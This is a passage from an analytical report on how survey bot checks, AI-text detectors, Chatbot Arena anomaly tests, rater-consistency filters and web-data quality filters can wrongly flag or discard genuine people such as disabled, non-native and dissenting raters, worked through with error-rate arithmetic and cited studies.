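| reCAPTCHA score, with a cut-off of 0.9 | 96% | 93% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 85% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Questions that AI is more likely than people to answer | 47% | 69% |

The visual illusions caught every AI agent but also failed 29% of the people, or about 36 of the 125. Blind participants would be unable to attempt them. Attention checks had a specificity of only 86%, meaning that they failed 14% of people, even though Prolific had chosen people with the highest approval ratings.

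Mouse tracking worked well in this sample, but it could mistake people who do not use a mouse for agents. Human participants averaged 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made six to ten, so a cut-off between these figures would classify someone who uses only a keyboard as an agent.

The bot check wrongly flagged none of the 125 people tested, which is compatible with a true false positive rate from zero to about 2.4%, or up to 24 people in every 1,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of testing *n* people without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), and for 125 people, 3/*n* is 2.4%.

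Even this limit applies only to people like those in the sample. If 3% of participants used a screen reader, a random sample of 125 would contain about four of them. Finding no errors among those four would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 53% for screen reader users. To show that a group's error rate is below 1%, a study would need to test about 300 of its members and find no errors.

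Choosing people with high approval ratings was a sensible way to make it more likely that the sample was human, but it could also leave out the people most at risk. Someone whose way of working had led researchers to reject earlier submissions would have a lower rating and be less likely to enter the test.

The result for AI agents is also limited, because the 125 runs came from only five agents. Repeated runs of one agent are likely to resemble each other, so the test is better evidence about those five agents than about new ones, though Prolific's own engineers had designed one of the five to avoid detection.

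### How common AI-completed answers are

Westwood's 2025 study showed that an AI system could complete surveys undetected, but it did not measure how often this happens. Prolific later funded a study of ten recruitment platforms, led by Gordon, that used the bot check as its main test. The study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), covered 5,200 respondents in 13 samples. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform.

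Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* treats the 13 samples as 13 companies and reports flag rates under 1% at twelve and about 16% at the thirteenth. Even the flagged answers on Mechanical Turk looked more like those of older scripted bots than of modern AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the AI agents the researchers tested outperformed people on nearly all measures.

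Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not made its tool available to outside researchers, so nobody else could verify it. Two of the study's authors work for the company. These are good reasons to want an independent replication, though they do not show that the figures are wrong.

The study also provides better evidence on false positives than the test of 125 people. If the check flagged at most 1% of everyone in a sample, it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the genuine people. But the rate could still be far higher within a small group. If 1% of respondents used screen readers, the check could flag all of them and still flag only 1% of the sample.

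*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reported much higher figures using a different set of tests. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed across seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The choice of platforms may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Genuine people may also fail more often at home than under supervision, and Prolific's check may miss agents unlike the five in its test. Neither study could confirm which of its online respondents were human.

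People who consult a chatbot during a study are a separate problem. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then used an AI classifier to find ChatGPT output that had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer, and checked the classifier against human judgements of 100 submissions.

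It found such help in only 1% of submissions and detected no increase over more than three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once. The 5% of workers who did so most accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues could not see the use of other chatbots, which most of these people also had access to. It could also be lower, because frequent ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average participant does. The 1% includes help that researchers had allowed, so it is not an estimate of cheating.

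Single surveys often produce higher estimates, as in the keystroke study. In a survey with several open questions, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none. The groups are small, but asking people not to use AI has the advantage of not excluding anyone.

Many people who use AI to answer surveys want help wording their answers, not forming an opinion. In a pilot survey on Prolific for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of participants said they did not use AI, 6% said they used it to generate or choose answers, and the rest said they used it for minor language revisions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in another survey of about 800 Prolific participants, the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. This may be especially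 true of people who have difficulty writing or are answering in a second language. A filter that removes their answers may discard genuine opinions because of how they are worded.

### How often a flag is right

Gordon reports that the LLM check had a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7% in Prolific's own test, meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flagged were AI-written. Precision falls as AI-written answers become rarer, so it can be lower in a study with a smaller share of them than the test had. If the check catches 90% of AI-written answers, for example, a precision of 98.7% implies that about a third of the answers in the test were AI-written.

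The next table assumes the same 90% sensitivity because Prolific has not published a figure. The last column shows a hypothetical group whose false positive rate is ten times as high.

| Share of answers that are AI-written | Flags that are right, at a 0.6% false positive rate | Flags that are right, at a 6% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 94% | 63% |
| 1% | 60% | 13% |

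In the bottom row, 100 of every 10,000 answers are AI-written. The check catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones. For the group in the last column, it wrongly flags 594, so about seven out of eight of that group's flags are mistakes.

A check that wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers overall can wrongly flag a much higher share of a small group's answers. If the group contributes 2% of the genuine answers, the check could wrongly flag 6% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's, and the overall rate would still be about 0.6%.

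The 60% in the table is probably too low for studies with many open questions. Sehgal and colleagues found 1% across all submissions, including those with no free-text questions, where the LLM check does not apply. If 9% of written answers involved AI, as the keystroke study suggests, about 94% of flags would be right.

A flag is also more reliable for some people than for others. The figures from Sehgal and colleagues imply that the heaviest users had help from ChatGPT on about 5.5% of their submissions, and everyone else on 0.4%. At the assumed sensitivity, a flag would be right about 90% of the time for one of the heaviest users but only 38% of the time for anyone else.

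Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining quality signals across each worker's studies instead of only checking individual responses. This works well when errors are random, because an honest person will rarely trigger many flags by chance, but badly when the errors have a lasting cause. For example, a person who dictates every answer could be flagged repeatedly and end up with the same record as a heavy chatbot user.

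The LLM check also misses much of the AI use that matters for preference data, because it examines only free text. About half of the AI-assisted submissions included help with ratings, choices or exact answers. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice, the check can't detect the AI use. It can also wrongly flag a rater who writes an honest explanation of their choice.

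### What a flagged person can do

A flag from Prolific's checks does not automatically reject a submission. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a help page for participants with the same title as the researchers' page, the following may happen:

1. The participant gets a warning and a reminder to answer in their own words. The researcher can review the flag and decides whether to approve the submission.
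2. After repeated flags, Prolific may temporarily stop the participant from taking studies. A timer shows when the restriction ends, and support staff cannot lift or shorten it.
3. If the researcher rejects the work for failing the check, the participant can ask the researcher to reconsider.
4. If that does not settle the matter, the participant can use Prolific's dispute process.

Prolific also promises that a staff member will do a thorough review before these flags lead to an account hold. Banks adds that a single rejection after a check will not cause a hold unless the participant already has a high overall rejection rate. These are real safeguards, and the warning makes the process more visible to participants than prescreening is.

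Participants have the least protection against the temporary restriction, because no one can lift it even if the flags were wrong. Prolific does not say how many flags trigger it. Suppose it takes two, and errors are independent. An honest participant who completes 100 studies that use the check then has a 12% chance of reaching two flags if the false positive rate is 0.6%, and a 98% chance if it is 6%.

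An appeal may also be difficult to decide. Prolific tells researchers that after a check it can access only the result, an estimated likelihood of AI or automated behaviour. Its staff therefore can't review the keystrokes to see whether they fit dictation. The participant can tell the researcher that they used dictation, but may have to reveal a disability to do so.

Researchers on Prolific rarely refuse payment. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of submissions completed with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of those completed without it. In studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, all 60 submissions that had been decided on were approved. Wrongful rejection is therefore probably uncommon, although these figures cover all submissions, not just those that a check flagged.

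### Detectors that read the text

Companies can also use software to check whether an AI wrote raters' explanations or example answers. These detectors analyze the text, not how the person entered it, so their mistakes depend on the writing, and dictation alone should not trigger them.

Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It is calculated from the probability that the model gives each word, or part of a word, based on the text before it:

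perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is that probability. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually generate likely words. A person who uses common words and simple sentences may also write text with low perplexity.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on human-written essays. The detectors classified more than half of the essays from an English test for non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by US eighth-grade students. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the non-native essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the US essays led the detectors to flag more of them. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact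 on Writing* (2025) reprints the results.

The study used only 179 essays, and the best detectors have improved since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older open-source detector flagged 95%.

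The detectors did worse on short texts. For restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, the false positive rate was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. A rater's explanation of a choice may be just as short.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%, and then adjust the detector to stay below it. This makes the trade-off between false positives and missed AI text explicit, but an overall limit still allows a higher rate for one group. Their study compares types of text and does not report results for non-native or disabled writers.

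### Whether second-language writers are still at risk

Later studies show bias against second-language writers in some detectors, but not in all. The largest comparison, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by US school students. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by English learners, but the effect was usually small. The most accurate detector gave English learners and other students almost identical average scores.

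The effect was concentrated among non-White English learners, whom seven detectors flagged significantly more often than other students, while only one detector did so for White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, since a difference is harder to detect in a smaller group and there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners but only 1,221 by White learners.

Results also vary by language and detector. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three families of detectors. The non-native writers' texts did not have lower perplexity than native speakers' texts, and current detectors worked well without relying on perplexity. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers of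 English.

A comparison between groups can also confuse language skill with topic or style. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing manuscripts by non-native writers before and after a professional editor improved the English. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the 13 detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing reduced the rate for the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%.

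Better English therefore does not reliably protect a writer from being flagged. The study had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison, so it cannot show that non-native writers do worse. Park and colleagues also used the detectors' standard settings, and a rate near 100% suggests that the cut-off is unsuited to academic writing by anyone.

AI detectors can flag formal writing even when a native speaker wrote it. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 56% of formal essays by native-speaking students at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. This matters for raters because their instructions may require a formal tone or a fixed structure.

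The wording of a task can also change a detector's score when the author stays the same. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had AI models write Russian texts on the same topics under different instructions. The scores of all four detection methods shifted, three in one direction and one in the other. This suggests that a company should test its detector on answers to its own tasks. The comparison used only AI-written texts, so it does not show how many human writers a strict template would put at risk.

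### Autistic and dyslexic writers

Some autistic people say they have been falsely accused of using AI, but the evidence from detectors is limited. For *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) collected 59,947 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums.

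Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and short posts were more likely to be flagged. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts, cutting each to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum where each person posted. Putting people in the wrong group would tend to hide a real difference, so the true gap could be larger. But some posts came from after 2020 and may have been AI-written, so some flags may have been correct. Posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity than the others, so Liang and colleagues' explanation of why detectors flag non-native writers does not seem to apply.

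These low rates may not hold for other kinds of writing. Park and colleagues tested what appears to be the same detector or a closely related one, and it flagged 93% of their human-written manuscripts. The type of text and the detector's version and settings could all contribute to the difference.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four detectors on essays by students with and without a recorded disability. The gaps between the two groups varied in size and direction across detectors. These gaps cannot be converted into false positive rates, because the paper reports evaluating only human-written texts but gives precision values that would be impossible on such texts alone. It also combines all disabilities into one category.

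None of these studies tests dyslexic writers separately. Unusual spelling could make their text less predictable and so less likely to be flagged as AI-written. Correcting the spelling with a writing tool could have the opposite effect, and pasting the corrected text into a survey might also trigger a behavioural check.

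## Filters that remove unusual votes and raters

Operators can also compare each person's votes or ratings with other people's and discard those that differ too much. This catches people who click at random, but it can also remove someone who read every answer carefully and followed every instruction, because the filter measures only how much they disagree with others.

### Chatbot Arena's anomaly test

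Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, published an anomaly test for the voting site now called Arena, which they described as a first step. The test treats each internet address as one voter, so it combines the votes of people who share an address. It works as follows:

1. A visitor votes on a pair of models, and the test looks up every earlier vote on the same pair. It codes a vote for the model listed first as 0 and a vote for the model listed second as 1. The order comes from a fixed list of models, not from their position on the screen.
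2. The test calculates a p-value for the new vote. This is one plus the number of earlier votes with the same or a higher code, divided by one plus the total number of earlier votes. A small p means that few people made this choice.
3. After each vote, the test updates the sum M = −2 Σ ln p, which rises quickly when a voter makes many rare choices.
4. At five random points between the first vote and the hundredth, the test compares M with a cut-off. The cut-off comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom, where *j* is the number of votes so far. This distribution describes how M would vary if each p were a random number between 0 and 1.
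5. The test flags the voter if M reaches the cut-off at any of these points. The operator sets a limit, α, on the chance of wrongly flagging a typical voter, and each of the five checks gets a fifth of it.

If 199 of 999 earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2, and adds 3.2 to M. A vote for the first model has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing. The published formula therefore adds to M for a rare choice only when that choice favours the model listed second, so it would never flag someone who kept choosing the first model while nearly everyone else chose the second.

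Most visitors cast too few votes for the test to affect them. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Someone who casts three votes has a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the five checks, compared with 97% for someone who casts 50.

### The trial on 50 users

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users. They picked the anomalous users by hand for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" sent 100 times. The normal users were a random sample of people with at least 50 votes and no odd prompts. *Chatbot Arena* reports the results for two values of α.

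| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users caught, out of 25 | 13 (52%) | 21 (84%) |
| Normal users wrongly flagged, out of 25 | 1 (4%) | 8 (32%) |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 93% | 72% |

The paper summarises these results as a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%. Those percentages appear to be the shares of the test's predictions that were correct at α = 0.1, where 13 of the 14 flagged users were anomalous and 24 of the 36 unflagged users were normal. The test flagged only 52% of the anomalous users at that setting, so its error rates have to be calculated from the counts, not taken from the summary.

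One wrong flag among 25 normal users means the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Precision would also be much lower on a site where few users are anomalous. If 20 of every 1,000 voters were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter setting (α = 0.1) would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag 39 normal voters. The looser setting would catch 17 and wrongly flag 314.

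The eight wrong flags at α = 0.3 are surprising because the published formula should almost never flag a voter whose choices follow the historical shares. Each of that voter's votes adds at most 0.74 to M on average, while the cut-off rises by more than 2. Either some of the normal users had tastes far from the average, or the trial used a version of the test that coded votes differently.

### A test that assumes similar preferences

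*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposed further defences for Arena, including another anomaly test based on the assumption that honest users will "show similar model preferences". The defender uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to make each choice, then multiplies these probabilities over all of a user's votes to get the likelihood of that user's record. The defender also simulates many honest users and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are at least as unlikely.

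The test counts every rare choice, whichever model comes first in the list. The experiments measured how many votes the test needed to detect simulated cheats, not how often it flagged sincere voters with unusual tastes. The researchers also found that a careful cheat could avoid detection by the simple version of the test, which a sincere voter has no reason to try.

Honest people could lose votes under some of the other proposals too. One is to limit each account's activity, and the researchers suggest possibly setting the limit at the median user's level. By definition, up to half of honest users do more than the median. Another is to reject prompts that have appeared before, or give them less weight, which would affect anyone who tries the same favourite question on every new model. The researchers also suggest requiring people to log in, but warn that users may behave differently once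 they are no longer anonymous.

Such defences make sense because companies and investors pay attention to the rankings, and a fairly small number of dishonest votes can change them. But when the paper appeared, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. If cheating is that rare, most of the people an anomaly test flags won't be cheating.

### Why frequent voters with unusual tastes are most at risk

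Each vote makes a sincere voter with different tastes more likely to be flagged. Suppose that in each comparison, 80% of earlier voters preferred the first model listed and 20% preferred the second. A typical voter picks the second model 20% of the time, a mild dissenter 40% and a strong dissenter 80%. The table shows each voter's chance of being flagged if a check takes place after the given number of votes.

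| Votes cast | Chatbot Arena's test (α = 0.1), strong dissenter | Likelihood test, mild dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 17% |
| 50 | 44% | 76% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% |

Even a typical person can have an odd record over ten votes by chance, so a test has to allow for that. Over 100 votes, luck evens out and any difference in taste remains. Each vote by the strong dissenter adds about 2.6 to M on average, while the cut-off rises by about 2.3, so M eventually exceeds it. The result correctly shows that this person differs from the average, but it is a mistake to treat that difference as a sign of dishonesty or carelessness.

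The two tests differ greatly in how much dissent they allow. Chatbot Arena's test would almost never flag the mild dissenter. The likelihood test would flag the strong dissenter 97% of the time after ten votes. It would flag a typical voter less than 1% of the time at any of the three points.

Chatbot Arena's test is also unlikely to flag anyone for votes between today's leading models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. A vote for the 20th model would have a p-value of about 0.42 and add 1.7 to M, but the cut-off would rise by more. A vote can bring a person closer to being flagged only if fewer than about 37% of earlier voters made the same choice. The likelihood test has no such limit and would almost certainly flag someone who chose the 20th model over the first in 40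 of 50 votes.

A person's votes can be unusual because of the questions they ask as well as their tastes. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on different kinds of prompt, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations. Both anomaly tests compare votes on the same models without accounting for the subject of the prompt. Someone who mostly asks about films could therefore look anomalous among programmers, even if they all judged the answers correctly.

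Language could have the same effect. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and less than 2% were in any other single language. If a model is excellent in English but poor in Vietnamese, Vietnamese speakers will vote against it more often than past voters did. Chiang and colleagues did not report flag rates by language, so the size of this risk is unknown.

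### Current rules at Arena and SciArena

Arena's public rules mainly concern how people vote. Arena's *FAQ* says visitors may vote as often as they like, but a vote affects the rankings only if the models' names were hidden at the time. Votes in Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves, do not count. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, confirms that the leaderboards are based on votes between two anonymous models.

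Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some votes from ordinary chats. In March, the site began turning 10% of single-model chats into battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. If the visitor skips the vote, Arena does not use that battle.

These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena kept the votes and added a term for each bias to its ranking formula. This corrects biases that many voters share without removing any voters, though it would not help with random or dishonest votes.

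Arena's *How It Works* lists both papers with anomaly tests among the company's research, but does not say whether either test is in use. The 2025 paper described malicious-user detection, bot protection and rate limits as defences Arena already had. In 2024 the site also removed conversations that named models or their developers, because a name could reveal which model was answering. A person who asked about OpenAI could therefore lose their vote, whichever answer they preferred.

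SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, uses Chatbot Arena's test, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They report in *SciArena* that a community member's votes count toward the leaderboard only if the person passes the test and consents to the terms of use. The site opened with votes from 102 researchers in four broad fields.

Voters in those fields rank the models differently. In January 2026, SciArena's scores implied that Claude 4 Opus would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 60% of votes on humanities and social science questions but only 39% on natural science questions. Chance may explain part of this gap, which is too small to trigger the test. Still, the gap shows that a vote can be unusual for the site as a whole but ordinary within the voter's field.

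Zhao and colleagues also checked a sample of community votes by hand. Of the 133 votes they could judge, 74% were clearly reasonable, 17% acceptable but open to dispute, and 9% wrong. Any method that compares voters with the majority will count some of the disputed votes against the people who cast them.

### Gold questions and agreement with researchers

Companies that pay raters often hide gold questions, whose answers the company has fixed in advance, among the real tasks. Raters who miss too many lose access to the work. This works well for finding careless raters when the answer is a matter of fact, such as whether a summary gives the right date, but when the question is which of two good answers is better, the gold answer is the opinion of whoever wrote the test.

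The *Chatbot Arena* paper shows how much careful people can disagree. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, as experts, to compare 160 pairs of answers for each of two match-ups and to check the facts with outside sources. Two experts agreed on 89.8% of pairs when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13b, and on 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to prompts that have no single correct answer.

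Suppose a company used one expert's choices as gold answers and required the other expert to match at least eight out of ten. The second expert would fail about 7% of the time on the first match-up and 34% of the time on the second. As models improve and their answers become harder to rank, a fixed pass mark will remove more of the careful raters even if nobody's work gets worse.

OpenAI used a test of this kind to choose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both tasks. They also graded candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they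 felt able to identify sensitive speech about. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project.

Screening did not clearly make the raters agree with each other more often. The screened raters, who produced the training data, agreed about 73% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. The comparison was not controlled and covers only one laboratory's practice in 2022, but it gives some reason to doubt that raters needed to share the researchers' opinions to work consistently.

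### Estimating reliability without gold answers

A company can also estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings alone. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at the correct label for each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when the guess is "harmful", and how often when it is "harmless".
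3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

In the simplest case, there are two equally common labels, and each rater is equally accurate on both. A rater with estimated accuracy *a* then gets the weight ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). The weight is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 60%, so one rater with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%.

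This method improves on a simple majority vote when each item has one correct label and raters make mistakes independently. It gives careless raters less weight and removes nobody. But it has no category for sincere disagreement, so it treats every departure from the estimated label as an error.

A rater who agrees with the estimated labels half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater who agrees less often gets a negative weight, so the method counts their "harmful" vote as evidence that the item is harmless. That makes sense for someone who has confused the two buttons, but it also turns the vote of someone who sincerely disagrees into support for the other side.

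### How removing dissent raises agreement

Suppose a company has ten people rate 20 items and removes anyone who agrees with the majority on less than 70% of them. Eight people give identical answers. The other two sincerely see eight of the items differently, perhaps because they use a screen reader and the question is whether an answer is easy to follow. These two agree with each other on all 20 items but with the majority on only 12, or 60%, so the company removes them.

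Average agreement between pairs of raters then rises from 86% to 100%. The work looks much more reliable, although nobody has become more careful. On the eight disputed items, the 20% minority is gone and the remaining votes are unanimous.

The change also affects a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry method, an 80% preference for one answer corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. No finite lead fits a unanimous preference, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until some other limit stops it. The resulting model predicts a far stronger preference on these items than the original ten people showed.

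Keeping the two raters and applying the Dawid-Skene method would barely change the labels. The method would estimate the two raters' accuracy at about 60% and the other eight's as almost perfect. The eight would decide all the disputed items, as in a majority vote, and the final labels would again show no sign of the dispute.

The 70% rule is still useful against random clicking. Someone who picks one of two labels at random has a 6% chance of matching the majority on at least 14 of the 20 items, so the rule would catch 94% of such people. But a score of 60% doesn't distinguish a random clicker from a sincere dissenter, because a random clicker matches the majority on 12 or more items about a quarter of the time.

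Other evidence in the same data can distinguish sincere dissenters from random clickers. Two random clickers would agree on all 20 items about one time in a million, so the two dissenters' complete agreement points to a shared view, unless they copied each other or used the same program. The company could also repeat some items later. A sincere dissenter should mostly give the same answers again, while a random clicker would repeat only about half of them.

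### Removing raters who contradict themselves

Testing whether raters agree with themselves seems fairer than testing whether they agree with the majority. SciArena's results suggest that the two tests measure different things. Its experts gave the same verdict 94% of the time when they judged an item again at least two weeks later, but agreed with a second expert only 82% of the time. If random variation were the only source of disagreement, the two figures should be about equal. Some of the gap may come from experts remembering their earlier answers, but much of it probably reflects stable differences of opinion.

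A consistency filter can also change the outcome. In a 2026 study by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts. The less consistent half of the raters saw less harm than the more consistent half, a difference of 13.2 points.

Removing raters can reverse the majority verdict. Suppose six of ten raters call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful. The company removes the five least consistent raters, four of whom had said "harmless". Of the five who remain, three say "harmful" and two say "harmless". A developer training a model to refuse harmful prompts would now teach it to refuse this one.

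The 13.2-point gap has at least two possible explanations, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the filter. The first is noise. If sincere ratings average 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and random ones average 50, a half with 44% random ratings would average 13.2 points lower than a half with none. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters would make the verdicts more accurate.

The second explanation is that these raters are more tolerant and less certain, so their ratings vary more on borderline content. In that case, removing them would discard a real opinion. Prompts that nearly everyone considers harmless could help distinguish the explanations. Random ratings would raise the average harm score for these prompts, while tolerance would keep it low or lower it further.

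Ghafouri and colleagues also found that they could not predict inconsistency from raters' recorded traits, so each demographic group should make up about the same share of raters after filtering as before. This counts against the explanation that the verdicts changed because the filter removed more members of a group that judges differently. The verdicts changed because passing the filter was related to the judgement itself.

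A company could therefore compare the mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities before and after such a filter, find no change, and wrongly conclude that the filter was neutral. Giving some groups more weight would not restore the original verdicts, because each group's share would be unchanged. The company would have to compare the ratings of the people it removed with those of the people it kept.

The finding does not rule out an effect on disabled people or other small groups. A study can test only the traits it records, and a dataset may include too few members of a group to reveal even a large difference. A person whose pain or fatigue comes and goes might also rate inconsistently one month and steadily the next, which a fixed trait such as age would not predict.

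### Separating disagreement from noise

Collecting many more ratings of each item makes it easier to tell disagreement from carelessness. If three people rate a conversation and one calls it unsafe, there is no way to know whether that person was careless or saw something the others missed. If 100 people rate it and most of the 20 who call it unsafe come from the same group, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless answers would normally be spread across groups.

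Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *DICES Dataset*, a collection of safety ratings of conversations with chatbots. In one part, more than 100 people each rated the same 350 conversations. The dataset keeps the individual ratings and links them to raters' characteristics, such as gender, age and race or ethnicity, so a developer can see how opinion is distributed instead of just a single verdict.

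This costs far more than collecting three ratings per item, and estimates for small groups are still imprecise. If ten of 100 raters belong to a group and five of those ten call a conversation unsafe, the standard error for the group is about 16 percentage points. Combining many conversations makes a general pattern easier to detect, but the group's view of any one conversation remains uncertain.

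Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) instead changed the statistical method. Their model, *NUTMEG*, uses information about raters' backgrounds to estimate a separate answer for each group, rather than one correct answer for everybody. It still flags people whose ratings appear to be noise, but a person who disagrees with the overall majority and agrees with their own group can count as reliable.

NUTMEG recovered the correct answers better than traditional methods that combine all raters, on both simulated and real data with systematic disagreement. Models trained on its labels also performed better than those trained on the traditional methods' labels. The researchers studied how the results depend on the size of the groups, how often they disagree and how many ratings are spam.

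NUTMEG can protect only the disagreements that follow the groups it is given. It would not have solved the problem that Ghafouri and colleagues found, because the raters' recorded traits did not predict who was inconsistent. It also needs enough sincere raters in each group to establish the group's view. In the example with ten raters, it could treat the two dissenters as a separate group if the company had recorded that they use screen readers. But if one of them had been clicking at random, the two would have disagreed on about half the items, and there would have been no third member whose answers could show which of them was careless.

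## Quality filters on written and spoken training data

Before developers collect preference data, they usually train the model to predict text, most of it from the public web. They filter this text to remove spam, boilerplate, machine-generated pages and abuse. But the filters rely on a page's wording and layout, so they also remove writing by real people. These writers seldom know that developers collected their work, so they cannot tell when a filter discards it.

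### One post and five filters

The following invented post is by someone who writes in African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she grown" means "she is grown".

> My sister been using a wheelchair since she was nine. Doctor still be talking to me and not her. She told him she grown. She want to ask about sex and birth control, same as anybody. He ain't say nothing.

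Developers combine filters in different ways, and any of these five could remove the post:

1. Layout rules delete text that does not look like prose. C4, the web collection behind the language model T5, leaves out lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. The post has exactly five sentences, so it passes. Without its full stops, it would fail.
2. Language identification estimates the probability that a page is in English. C4 required 0.99, while the developers of the model LLaMA required only 0.5, using a different program. If both programs gave the post 0.95, it would pass LLaMA's filter and fail C4's.
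3. A word blocklist deletes every page that contains a listed word. C4's list includes "sex", so it removes the post, although the subject is health care.
4. A quality classifier scores a page by its resemblance to chosen examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Each word or short phrase adds to the score or lowers it. A short post about family has little in common with Wikipedia and would probably score low.
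5. A perplexity filter removes text that is hard for a language model to predict, often a small model trained on Wikipedia. Suppose the model gives a typical word in the post a probability of 1/200, but gives four words, such as "grown" without "is", only 1/20,000. These four words raise the perplexity of the 40-word post from 200 to 317. In a 400-word article, they would raise it only to 209.

Some quality filters remove text with high perplexity, while many AI-text detectors flag text with low perplexity. A developer who uses both can lose unusual writing to the quality filter and very plain writing to the detector.

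### What C4's word list removed

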